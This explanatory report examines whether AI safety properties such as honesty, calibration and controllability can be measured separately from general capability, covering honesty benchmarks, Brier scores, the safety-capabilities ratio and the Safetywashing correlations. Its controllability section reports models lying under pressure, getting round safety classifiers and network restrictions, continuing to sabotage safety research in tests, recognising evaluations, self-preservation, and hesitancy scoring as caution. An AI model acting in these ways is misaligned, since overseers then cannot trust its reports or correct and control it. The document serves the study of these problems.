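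Later scores suggest that training choices matter more than size or general competence. On the Scale Labs leaderboard, Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, scores 79%, while GPT-4.5 Preview and an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from about a year later, score 57% and 56%. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning scores 95%, so developers can evidently produce models that rarely lie under this kind of pressure. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives about 45% for its own programming model and 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model from OpenAI. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarizes another experiment with the benchmark, in which honesty varied widely even among models of similar size and accuracy.

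Ren and colleagues also estimated how strongly each model preferred honest outcomes by having it choose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report. Models with a stronger preference for honesty tended to lie less. The correlation was moderate, but one would expect it if lying depended on a model's dispositions as well as its knowledge.

Direct interventions can also improve honesty itself. Ren and colleagues raised the honesty scores of two older Llama models by 12.2 and 8.8 points by adding an instruction to be honest. Training small add-on modules to shift the models' internal activity towards its pattern under an honest instruction raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports larger gains from adjusting a model's internal activity while it runs. Three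 versions of the technique raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%, with smaller improvements on scenarios unlike those used to develop it. None of these figures measures the effect on the models' coding or planning.

Honesty may also be separate from skill at deceiving. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compares the honesty scores of 12 models with how often they win as the impostor in a social deduction game, where winning depends on misleading the other players, and finds no statistically significant link. GPT-5, for example, scored high on honesty and was about average as an impostor. With only 12 models and a game so unlike a question-and-answer test, a real link could easily have gone unnoticed, but the result is what we would expect if honesty were a disposition and deceiving well were an ability.

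### Does thinking longer make a model more honest?

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) tests models on everyday dilemmas in which the honest option has a drawback. In one, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and admitting whose work it was would cost the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model has to recommend either the honest or the deceptive option. Models favoured honesty in about 80% of cases when they had to answer immediately, more often when they reasoned first, and more often still when they reasoned at length. These results might make honesty look like a product of intelligence after all.

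Yuan and colleagues don't think the models were reasoning their way to a better conclusion. They cut the reasoning off just before the decision and had another model predict the outcome. It correctly predicted about 97% of the honest recommendations but did no better than chance on the deceptive ones.

They also found that trivial disturbances had a similar effect to reasoning. Rewording the question, sampling a second answer or adding random noise to the network's internal activity turned many deceptive answers into honest ones, and rarely did the reverse. The researchers suggest that honest answers are more stable, so almost any disturbance tends to move a model towards them. Part of the asymmetry may arise because most answers were honest to begin with. Either way, random noise doesn't make a model more intelligent, so the result gives little support to the idea that honesty is a reasoning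 skill. However, the experiment tested recommendations in dilemmas, not statements that contradict a model's beliefs.

The leaderboard figures on reasoning are mixed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72% without extended reasoning and 82% with it, while OpenAI's o3-mini drops from 50% to 49% to 47% as its reasoning effort goes from low to high.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A weather forecaster is perfectly calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. An evaluator can test a language model the same way, by collecting the answers it gives with 70% confidence and checking whether 70% of them are right. Evaluators can turn this into a score in more than one way, and their choice determines whether calibration appears to be a form of general capability.

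The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Take a model that always states confidence c and is right a fraction p of the time. When it is right the squared gap is (1 − c)², and when it is wrong the squared gap is c². The average is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (p − c)² + p(1 − p).

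The first term on the right, (p − c)², is the calibration error. The second, p(1 − p), is the refinement term, which doesn't contain the stated confidence. It is largest, at 0.25, for a model that is right half the time, and it falls to zero as accuracy approaches 100%. For a model whose confidence varies, each term is the average of its values at the different confidence levels.

The other common measure, root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, is the square root of the first term alone. The two measures can rank the same models in opposite orders:

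| Model | Right | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Refinement term | Brier score | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | always 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| B | 90% | always 80% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B, recalibrated | 90% | always 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| C | 60% | 90% on half its answers (90% right), 30% on the rest (30% right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |

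Model B has a much better Brier score than model A, even though A is perfectly calibrated and B is not. B's miscalibration worsens its score by only 0.01, while its higher accuracy improves it by 0.15. A developer could therefore report a large improvement in "calibration" just by making the model more knowledgeable.

Real models behave in much the same way. *Safetywashing* compared both measures with accuracy on MMLU, an exam-style test that covers many subjects. Across chat models, the correlation with accuracy was 95.5% for the Brier score and 20.1% for RMS calibration error. For image-recognition models, the figures were 98.5% and 15.2%. A safety property can therefore correlate strongly or weakly with capability, depending on the formula used to measure it.

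The Brier score is still useful for comparing calibration methods on a single model, because accuracy stays roughly fixed. If model B's confidence rises from 80% to 90%, its Brier score improves from 0.10 to 0.09, entirely because of better calibration.

Models A and C are equally accurate and both have zero calibration error, but only C's confidence helps a user judge which answers to rely on. For safety, this is perhaps the most valuable property of a confidence estimate. Only the refinement term captures it, and that term also reflects plain accuracy. Producing such estimates takes a kind of competence, because the model must distinguish questions it is likely to answer correctly from those it is likely to get wrong. RMS calibration error separates well from general capability partly because it does not measure this skill.

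Calibration can also get worse as other things improve. In the comparison in *Safetywashing*, RMS calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models, which have not been trained as assistants. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a related problem on a test of factual questions that the model must answer from memory. Its accuracy was 11% higher than its predecessor Opus 4.8's, but its rate of false answers was also 6% higher. Both could rise because the model abstained less often. The net score, right answers minus wrong ones, improved, but anyone who cares mainly about avoiding confident falsehoods would consider the result worse.

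### Controllability

Askell and colleagues considered adding a fourth word to their list, "handleable", to describe an assistant that responds to feedback and carries out instructions as the humans intended. They note that this is similar to corrigibility. Controllability in this wide sense includes following instructions accurately, staying within authorised scope, and accepting correction or shutdown. General competence affects these quite differently.

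Following instructions accurately is mostly a matter of competence. A model given ten constraints may break one because it lost track of it. Stronger models will usually do better, and a method that improves instruction-following will usually make a rival's systems more useful. Disposition matters when a model understands a constraint and disregards it, but a test that counts broken constraints can't easily distinguish that from forgetting.

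To stay within its authorised scope, a model has to recognise the limits of that scope and respect them when they get in the way of the task. Competence helps a model recognise limits, but it also gives the model more ways round them. A model too weak to get past a network restriction will stay behind it whatever its dispositions are. While monitoring its own use of Opus 5, Anthropic found attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. It concluded that the model had been trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. If so, persistence, which users normally value as part of helpfulness, made the model harder to control in these cases.

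Caution can be mistaken for competence. In one set of simulated incidents, Anthropic asked models to investigate a failing computer job. The evidence was confusing, and the correct response was to take no action. Opus 4.7 scored higher than Mythos 5, a considerably stronger model, which Anthropic attributes to Opus 4.7's general hesitancy rather than a more thorough investigation. A model that never acted would have got a perfect score. Adding cases where the model should act would help distinguish careful investigation from hesitancy.

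Accepting shutdown takes very little competence. Resisting it takes much more, because the system has to notice what is about to happen, work out how to prevent it and have the means to do so. As general competence grows, a system disposed to resist therefore becomes harder to stop, while one disposed to comply needs hardly any extra ability to do so. Accepting correction takes more competence than accepting shutdown, because the system has to understand what it did wrong and apply the lesson in other situations.

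Developers have begun to score some of these behaviours. Anthropic's automated audit runs about 3,200 simulated investigations on each model. Its measures include taking actions without the required human approval, probing the limits of its computing environment for no good reason, and unprompted self-preservation. Opus 5 did as well as or better than the less capable Opus 4.8 on all three. So a more capable model isn't necessarily less controllable, at least on a developer's tests of its own product. The self-preservation measure comes closest to testing shutdown, but it covers only unprompted behaviour, so a model could pass it and still resist a direct order to stop.

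The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 for the same system card. In one test, it gave the model a record of work in which the model had already begun to undermine safety research, and checked whether it would continue. Opus 5 continued in 2 of 1,482 samples (about 0.1%), compared with 0.8% for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 and 13.6% for Mythos 5. Anthropic considers Opus 5 and Mythos 5 comparable in their ability to do AI research, yet Mythos 5 continued about a hundred times as often. That difference is hard to explain if control is just another aspect of competence.

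The institute warns against relying too heavily on such results, because the models can tell its tests from real use. When asked to pick the real record from a pair, Opus 5 was right 95% of the time in one comparison, against 72% for Opus 4.7. Opus 5 seldom mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test, but it may have been able to recognise one without saying so. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would produce the same low figure. Greater competence can therefore make a model's disposition harder to measure, even if it leaves the disposition unchanged.

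### Which parts separate

| Part | Role of general competence | Separable from general capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding a request and being able to fulfil it | It is general competence | No |
| Being disposed to help | Makes the disposition more useful | Largely, but not by preference judgements |
| Accuracy | It is general competence | No |
| Matching confidence to how often one is right | Small | Yes with RMS calibration error, no with the Brier score |
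| Knowing which of one's answers are right | Substantial | Partly |
| Saying what one believes | Supplies stable beliefs | Yes, with some leakage through the scoring |
| Following instructions accurately | Large | Mostly not |
| Staying within authorised scope | Helps to recognise limits and to get round them | Partly |
| Accepting correction | Needed to understand and apply the correction | Partly |
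| Accepting shutdown | Very small for complying, large for resisting | Yes in concept, but the evidence is thin |

The parts of safety that separate best from capability are dispositions that a model can act on without much skill. A high score on these is also the least reassuring by itself, because the harm a system can do depends on its abilities too. For example, when a classifier flags a request to Opus 5, Anthropic's safeguards may pass it to Opus 4.8, which scores slightly worse on several measures of alignment. Anthropic argues that this can still be safer because the older model is less able to help with anything dangerous.

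## The safety-capabilities ratio and its arithmetic

Sending a flagged request to an older, weaker model makes sense only if someone has weighed what each model tends to do against what it can do. Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to do this kind of weighing for every new method, and advise them to improve the balance between safety and general capability or, "so to speak", a safety-capabilities ratio.

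Hendrycks and Mazeika explain the idea with a chart that plots general capability against the score on a safety test. Model A is the starting point. Model B has a higher safety score than A and the same general capability, while model C is higher on both. A researcher who published only the safety score could present either B or C as progress. But C is more intelligent than A, and intelligence has a mixed effect on safety, so we can't tell from the chart whether C is safer overall. Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that B is the clearer improvement in safety and that C doesn't improve the balance between safety and capability.

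In practice, they ask researchers to measure how much a method improves both the safety score and measures that correlate with general capability, such as ImageNet accuracy or rewards in Atari games. They also give cautious researchers a stricter rule, to avoid gains in general capability altogether. That would rule out model C no matter how much its safety score had risen.

Their worked example is anomaly detection. They score detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen anomaly a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen normal input. Random guessing scores 50% and perfect detection scores 100%. Because AUROC rises with accuracy among ordinary image classifiers, a team could claim progress on anomaly detection just by building a better classifier. If the trend continued, though, even a classifier with 100% accuracy would reach an AUROC of only about 88%. Exceeding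 that would require methods that lift models above the trend line.

Outlier exposure trains an anomaly detector on varied real anomalies, which makes it much better at detecting kinds it has never seen. Hendrycks and Mazeika expect little spillover from this. The main route they can think of is active learning, in which a model is trained next on the examples where its predictions are least certain. Better uncertainty estimates might make this more powerful, but Hendrycks and Mazeika note that uncertainty-based active learning isn't very powerful at present.

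### Objections and replies

Some researchers think they must advance capabilities to study the safety problems of later systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of neglected and tractable safety problems don't require this. The rest of the field is advancing capabilities anyway, so safety researchers can wait and use the results. Their argument is persuasive as long as such problems remain. If the only unsolved problems needed stronger models, there would be a better case for accepting some spillover.

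Another objection comes from teams that trust their own motives and want to build powerful AI before less scrupulous competitors do. Hendrycks and Mazeika strongly doubt that anyone could reliably keep a large lead over the whole field. They argue that even with such a lead, spending the resources on safety research instead might reduce risk more.

They partly agree that safety work might also create a false sense of security and lead companies to deploy systems earlier. They thought false confidence was a problem to guard against, but one for later, because many companies had no safety research team in 2022.

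They also call a "safety vs. capabilities" framing counterproductive. They don't consider capability bad in itself, and expect that humanity will eventually need it to reach its full potential. They would like capabilities researchers to focus on the benefits of AI and safety researchers on its worst risks, with the two groups cooperating as security engineers do with other software engineers.

### The checklist

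Hendrycks and Mazeika also provide a questionnaire, the "x-risk sheet", which researchers can fill in and attach to a paper. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a risk of permanently curtailing humanity's potential.) Six of its 15 questions concern the balance between safety and capability. Two of these invite a written answer: how the work improves safety more than general capabilities, and how it might hasten general capabilities or existential risks. The other four are boxes to tick if the work:

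- advances tasks that capabilities researchers already study;
- helps with any of a long list of general goals;
- concerns a skill that general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts in people;
- improves safety along with, or as a result of, other capabilities.

The list of general goals includes reasoning, planning and data compression, as expected, but also helpfulness, informativeness and "executing clear instructions". Helpfulness is one of the three words Askell and colleagues used to define an aligned assistant. A shutdown command is a clear instruction, so on a literal reading, a method that makes systems obey it more often would count as advancing a general goal.

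This list doesn't follow from a definition, so the line between safety and capability is a stipulation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, openly makes a similar one. It grants that safety is an aspect of performance, since nobody wants an unsafe agent, but reserves "performance" for narrower qualities such as cost, speed and reasoning ability. Stipulating is fine, but the choice determines which half of the ratio a result belongs to. The two officials who disagreed over whether better obedience to shutdown commands was a gain in safety or in capability would count it in different halves, so the ratio would rise for one and fall for the other.

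Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) give an example of candid self-assessment in *The Expertise Problem*, which studies preference training where some human judges know more than others about particular questions. With four simulated judges, sending each question to the most expert one raised the average reward from 259 to 890 on a walking task and from 396 to 756 on a pole-balancing task, though results varied widely between runs.

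In their x-risk sheet, they hope the work will improve AI performance on tasks whose goals are hard to specify, including alignment research. They admit that it may also make agents more helpful and better at sequential decisions, and refer readers to Hendrycks and Mazeika for the counterargument. They add that better reward models could reduce the expertise people need to train advanced systems for antisocial purposes. They expect a benefit on balance, but say that the details of their project are unlikely to outweigh strong views about preference training in general. A reader who already considers preference training capabilities research will therefore probably still think so.

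Their experiments couldn't settle the matter either, because the only score is the reward. It measures both how well the agent learned what its judges wanted, which sounds like alignment, and how well it walks, which sounds like capability, so the same number would have to go on both sides of the ratio.

Other researchers have answered more briefly. Hou and Green (2023), in *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, argue that their conceptual framework promotes safety more than it hinders it. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which steers models by adjusting their internal activity, claims no broad gain in capability because the model is fixed. That argument is weak, since a few worked examples in a prompt can also raise a fixed model's scores. *HarmBench* (2024), a test of whether models refuse harmful requests under attack, concedes that attack tools could conceivably improve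 general capabilities, but judges that the reduction in misuse currently outweighs that risk. All three give reasons to expect little spillover, but none reports a measured change in capability.

Even the sample answers that Hendrycks and Mazeika supply depend on judgement. One concerns a set of 25 text adventure games for testing whether agents behave morally. To run the experiments faster, the developers modified a widely used software library so that it generated text more efficiently. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge that this contributes to capabilities research, but leave the box for general goals unticked because similar tools already existed.

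### Three rules the ratio might mean

Write S and C for a model's safety and capability scores before a method is applied, S′ and C′ for the scores afterwards, and ΔS and ΔC for the changes. "Improve the ratio" could then mean any of three rules:

- **Quotient rule:** make S′/C′ as high as possible, and at least higher than S/C.
- **Exchange-rate rule:** make ΔS/ΔC as high as possible, so that each point of capability comes with many points of safety.
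- **No-spillover rule:** raise S while keeping ΔC close to zero.

When the scores are positive, S′/C′ exceeds S/C exactly when S′/S exceeds C′/C. The quotient rule therefore requires safety to grow by a larger percentage than capability. Here are five invented methods, each applied to a model that starts with 50 points on both scales:

| Method | ΔS | ΔC | S′/C′ | ΔS/ΔC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +20 | +4 | 1.30 | 5 |
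| Q | +6 | +1 | 1.10 | 6 |
| R | +3 | 0 | 1.06 | undefined |
| T | +5 | −10 | 1.38 | −0.5 |
| U | −5 | −10 | 1.13 | 0.5 |

Among P, Q and R, each rule has a different winner. P has the highest quotient, Q has the best exchange rate, and only R has no spillover.

The exchange rate is undefined when capability doesn't change, because calculating it means dividing by zero. Model B in the chart, the case that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend, therefore has no exchange rate. The rate is also unreliable when the change in capability is close to zero. If safety rises by 5 points and capability by 0.1, the exchange rate is 50. But if the capability figure could be off by 0.5 either way, the true change lies between −0.4 and +0.6, and the exchange rate could be −12.5, 8.3 or arbitrarily large.

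The sign of the exchange rate is also misleading when capability falls. T and U leave the model equally capable, and T leaves it 10 points safer than U does, but T's exchange rate is −0.5 and U's is +0.5.

The quotient rule has the opposite fault, in that it rewards damage to the model. T ranks first in the table largely because it makes the model worse at everything except safety. U reduces safety and still ranks above Q and R. Taken literally, the ratio therefore encourages the opposition between safety and capability that Hendrycks and Mazeika warn against.

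They discuss a real method that resembles T. Adversarial training exposes an image classifier to pictures that an attacker has altered to fool it. The classifier becomes harder to fool, but it becomes less accurate on ordinary pictures and costs considerably more to train. They count this as directly improving the balance, but report that, because of these drawbacks, most real-world image classifiers don't use the method. The ratio alone doesn't reflect this problem, but an earlier question on the x-risk sheet covers it by asking whether an approach trades off strongly against capability or economic value. If it does, competing developers may not adopt it unless regulators require it.

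### How the answer depends on the scale

Suppose a method raises the share of safety tests that a model passes from 0.90 to 0.99, and the model's score on a capability test from 60 to 66. Both increase by 10%, so the ratio S/C stays at 0.015.

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend another way of counting reliability. A system that succeeds with probability p has k "nines of reliability", where

k = −log₁₀(1 − p).

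Counted in nines, a success rate of 90% is 1, 99% is 2 and 99.9% is 3. On this scale, the same method doubles safety from 1 to 2, and the safety-capabilities ratio rises by about 82%.

The capability score can be recounted too. If the test is multiple choice with four options, a model that guesses will score about 25, so one could reasonably count only the points above 25. The table shows all four combinations:

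| Safety counted as | Capability counted as | Ratio before | Ratio after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tests passed | Raw score | 0.90/60 = 0.0150 | 0.99/66 = 0.0150 | none |
| Nines of reliability | Raw score | 1/60 = 0.0167 | 2/66 = 0.0303 | +82% |
| Share of tests passed | Points above guessing | 0.90/35 = 0.0257 | 0.99/41 = 0.0241 | −6% |
| Nines of reliability | Points above guessing | 1/35 = 0.0286 | 2/41 = 0.0488 | +71% |

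The model behaves the same way in every row. How someone chose to write down the results determines whether the method improved the ratio, worsened it or left it unchanged.

One of the three causes is that safety and capability have no common unit. Scoring capability out of 1,000 instead of 100 divides every ratio by ten. This doesn't affect whether the ratio rises or falls, but a value such as 0.015 can't be interpreted by itself, and ratios from different pairs of tests can't be compared. Researchers can express a capability gain as the extra computing power that would have produced it (a compute-equivalent gain), but this doesn't give safety the same unit.

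Another problem is that capability scores have no true zero. A model that scores zero on a test may still have some capability, just as there is still heat at 0°C. Going from 10°C to 20°C doubles the number, but the same change in Fahrenheit, from 50° to 68°, is a 36% increase. Moving the zero can therefore reverse the result of the quotient rule. It doesn't affect the exchange rate, which uses only differences.

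More sophisticated capability scores also have an arbitrary zero and unit. In the standard model of educational testing, success depends only on a(θ − b), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is the slope, or how sharply success depends on ability. Adding 100 to every θ and b leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling every θ and b and halving every a. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many models and benchmarks on one scale, fixes the zero and unit by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, though any other benchmark could have served as the anchor.

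The remaining cause is curvature. A share and a number of nines both have a natural zero, but equal steps on one are unequal on the other. Going from 90% to 99% adds nine percentage points and going from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.9, but each adds one nine. Switching between these scales can change both the exchange rate and the quotient.

The better safety scale depends on the kind of harm. If failures are annoying but recoverable, percentage points are the natural measure because they track the number of failures prevented. Going from 90% to 99% reliability prevents 90 failures per 1,000 uses, while going from 99% to 99.9% prevents only nine. For a permanent catastrophe, Hendrycks and Mazeika argue for counting nines. Their model, which they admit is simple, assumes that such a catastrophe strikes at random at a constant rate, so each extra nine makes civilisation last ten times as long on average.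 But nines are hard to measure. An AI model that passes every test appears to have infinitely many, although 300 passes in a row support only about two.

The scale also matters for a popular rule that sounds more demanding than a ratio. In *Towards AI-45° Law*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) propose that safety and capability should improve at the same rate, which they draw as a 45° line. They allow some deviation, but place catastrophic "red lines" where capability has run far ahead of safety. *R²AI* (2025) and *Physical AI* (2026) have since adopted the principle. But stretching either axis changes the line's angle, and the law as stated doesn't specify how many points of safety match one point of capability. Even with agreed units, the rule would conflict with Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice, because a model that gains equally in both could follow the 45° line perfectly and still be, for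 them, another model C.

Economists often avoid the problem of units by using elasticities, which compare percentage changes. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) uses the elasticity of safety with respect to performance to describe how much harder safety becomes to achieve as performance rises. In the constructed example, a 10% gain in safety alongside a 10% gain in capability gives an elasticity of 1. If safety is measured in nines, the same safety gain is 100%, and the elasticity is 10. An elasticity therefore doesn't depend on the units of a scale, but it still depends on where the scale's zero is and on its curvature.

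### What survives a change of scale

Changing the scale doesn't affect whether a safety or capability score rises, falls or stays the same, as long as better results get higher scores. It is therefore safest to publish the changes in both safety and capability, and to name the tests and scales used. The two measurements that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend provide both changes. Readers can then apply whatever rule they like, but they still have to ask what the safety test leaves out. For instance, *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) warns that a model can pass its checks and be unsafe in other ways.

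Evaluators can also compare methods by dominance. One method dominates another if it is better in one respect and at least as good in the other. This needs no common unit, but it requires deciding whether more capability is good or bad. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* advises developers to expand the Pareto frontier, the set of designs that nobody can improve in one respect without making them worse in another. Its usual method is to improve the performance of a safe design. For a developer who wants more of both safety and capability, P dominates every other method in the table of five. For a state that wants to give a rival as little capability as possible, none of P, Q and R dominates another, but T dominates R. Dominance does not settle many choices, including the common one between a large safety gain with some spillover and a small safety gain with none.

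Settling those cases requires converting both changes into a common unit, and expected harm is the obvious candidate. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to show a reduction in total risk. In the constructed example, if the harm from each failure is proportional to the capability score, the method cuts expected harm by 89%, from 0.10 × 60 = 6 units to 0.01 × 66 = 0.66 units. Because the method makes failures ten times rarer, it reduces expected harm unless the extra capability makes each failure at least ten times as harmful.

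A state considering sharing the method must also count the harm a rival could do with a system that works as intended. If sharing raises that harm from 10 units to 16, total expected harm rises from 16 to 16.66, and sharing is a mistake despite the excellent safety result. If that harm rises only to 12, the total falls to 12.66 and sharing is worthwhile, even though the ratio is the same in both cases.

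The weights are hard to find. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. The monthly chance of catastrophe rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge accumulates, so both can be measured by their effect on that chance. In a scenario where full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially in the early months, reduces the chance to 51%. Where the chance is 25%, such a shift reduces it to 14%. Gan presents these figures as consequences of assumed risks, not as estimates. Among the rules he tests, committing a fixed share of computing power to safety research has little downside, unless safety work also advances capability.

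A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), finds that whether a policy raises or lowers the chance of catastrophe can depend on how productive safety research is. When research is only a quarter as productive as assumed, a ceiling on risk raises the chance of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points, because development has to slow down so much that the lower monthly risk adds up to a higher total over the extra months.

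## Correlation between safety scores and general capability

A ratio of safety to capability describes one method's effect on one model. An easier way to look for a link between safety and capability is to check whether more capable existing models also do better on safety tests. Hendrycks and Mazeika did this for anomaly detection. *Safetywashing* does it for about twenty tests of language models, covering alignment, ethics, bias, truthfulness and security.

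The title is the researchers' word for presenting capability progress as safety progress. They think companies do this to improve their image and academics do it to win grants. It also happens by default, because people tend to count whatever a safety team publishes as safety research.

### How the calculation works

The researchers began with a table with a row for each of 26 chat models and a column for each of 12 ordinary tests, including school mathematics, common-sense reasoning and medical exam questions. They standardised each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise, a test with scores ranging from 10 to 90 would count for more than one with scores ranging from 70 to 80.

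They then reduced each model's 12 standardised scores to a single capability score by principal component analysis. With two tests, each model would be a point on a flat chart. If the models that did well on one test also did well on the other, the points would form a long, narrow cloud. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's capability score is its position along that direction. The same method works with 12 tests, where the chart has 12 dimensions. The score is a weighted sum of the 12 results, with the largest weights on the tests that correlate most strongly with the others.

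This single number captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. Some simple algebra shows where such a figure comes from. If 12 standardised tests all have the same correlation r with each other, the first principal component captures a share of

(1 + 11r) / 12.

The average correlation between capability tests was 0.675, for which the formula gives 70.2%. "General capability" here just summarizes the fact that models that are good at one of these tests are usually good at the rest. Among 27 base models, the capability score also had a 96.5% correlation with the computing power used in training.

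A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about the paper, asked why the researchers hadn't just averaged the test scores. One of the researchers replied that an average would probably give very similar results. The choice of tests may matter more. None of the 12 requires a model to use tools or carry out a long task, so the score could easily miss a spillover into those skills.

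The last step was to compare capability with safety. The researchers reversed some safety scores so that higher always meant safer, then calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the orders in which two scores place the same models. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are n models with no ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety. The two ranks differ by 1 for four of the models and by 0 for the other, so Σd² is 4 and the rank correlation ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give roughly 0. Because only the order counts, ρ is the same whether safety is recorded in percentage points or in nines of reliability. Rank correlation therefore avoids much of the trouble that the choice of scale causes for the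 ratio.

### Results for the chat models

*Safetywashing* gives correlations as percentages, so 40% means a ρ of 0.40.

| Safety test | What a high score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Drawing inferences from text written to fool older models | 81.5% |
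| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversing in a way that an AI judge rates highly | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| BBQ, clear questions | Using information that settles the answer | 76.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
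| CrowS-Pairs | Not favouring stereotyped sentences | 28.5% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not filling gaps with stereotypes | −37.3% |
| Jailbreak resistance (three tests) | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| Hazardous knowledge (three tests) | Getting questions relevant to weapons or cyberattacks wrong | −81.1% to −87.5% |

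The researchers treat correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, they give an average correlation of 67.5% between capability tests and a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university admissions tests.

Comparing the table's correlations with 67.5% makes safety tests look a little more like capability tests than they are. The 67.5% figure is for correlations between single tests, whereas the table correlates single tests with a combined score, in which the quirks of individual tests partly cancel out. If a thirteenth capability test had a correlation of r = 0.675 with each of the other 12, its correlation with their combined score would be r√(12 / (1 + 11r)), or about 81%. ETHICS, ANLI and TruthfulQA still reach that level, and MT-Bench and GPQA come close. Chatbot Arena is well below it, so users' votes probably reflect something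 besides what the 12 tests measure.

### Two names for one quantity

The jangle fallacy is the belief that two things differ because they have different names, when they are the same. The researchers suspect that it occurs in several areas of safety research.

GPQA is perhaps the clearest case. Its designers wanted to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do, so they needed questions that non-experts can't answer even with a search engine. The safety research is the method of supervision, while a model's score on the questions alone just measures how much science it can do. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses GPQA as half of its measure of general capability. Similarly, *Safetywashing* classes Chatbot Arena as an alignment test, while *PropensityBench* (2025) uses ratings from the same leaderboard, since renamed LMArena, to represent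 general capability.

Tests in the same safety research area can differ widely in how strongly their scores correlate with general capability. "Adversarial robustness" includes a set of naturally confusing photographs, on which scores have a 97.9% correlation with ordinary image-recognition accuracy. It also includes photographs that an attacker has subtly altered, where the correlation is −41.8%. AdvGLUE, a language test in the same area, adds typos, paraphrases and other distractions to standard questions. Its correlation with capability is 65.5%, compared with 61.7% for the original questions, so the distractions didn't reduce the correlation.

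BBQ, a test of social bias, includes some questions that give enough information to settle the answer and others that don't, where the model should say it can't tell. The designers included the clear questions only for comparison, but *Safetywashing* notes that Google DeepMind reported scores on them as a safety result for its Gemma models. *Safetywashing* concludes that instructions for using a test do little to prevent such mistakes. It favors tests that can't reward capability, such as the calibration measure that leaves out the accuracy term of the Brier score.

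### Moral knowledge and moral disposition

The machine ethics results suggest a more principled division between tests of ability and tests of disposition. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise what most people consider wrong, and its scores rise with capability. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what a model tends to do, and their scores fall as capability rises. The researchers propose this division only tentatively. They warn that a test of disposition may still correlate with capability, and want evaluators to calculate the correlation each time.

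Sycophancy still fails the test of statistical separability, because its −66.8% correlation with capability is about as strong as the correlation between two capability tests, only negative. Developers therefore can't rely on greater capability to cure sycophancy. Preference training may contribute to the correlation, since people like to hear that they are right, but it is unlikely to be the main cause because the base models had a correlation of −65.6%. The MACHIAVELLI result is harder to interpret because scores changed little from model to model, so the ranking may rest on small differences.

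### Why the correlation doesn't measure spillover

TruthfulQA scores probably rise with capability because models with more knowledge repeat fewer misconceptions. A state deciding whether to share a method for avoiding misconceptions needs to know whether it would also make a rival's models better at planning or coding. The 81.2% correlation between TruthfulQA scores and capability doesn't show whether the effect also runs in that direction.

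A third factor could also produce the correlation. A reader of the post pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer, and that developers may have done more safety work on newer models. Safety and capability scores would then rise together even if neither affected the other. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations aren't causal and that they depend on which models and tests one includes. The researcher sees them as a starting point for asking which safety problems will remain as models get bigger. Correlations are better suited to that question than to showing causation. If larger models make fewer mistakes about common misconceptions anyway, safety researchers can work on other problems.

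A low correlation doesn't rule out spillover either. Developers had trained all 26 chat models to follow instructions. If this training had raised every model's capability score by two points, the models would still rank in the same order, and every correlation in the table would be unchanged. This method therefore can't detect a spillover that affects all models equally, however large it is. This is a serious gap because the safety techniques with the largest effect on the industry are the ones that nearly everyone has adopted.

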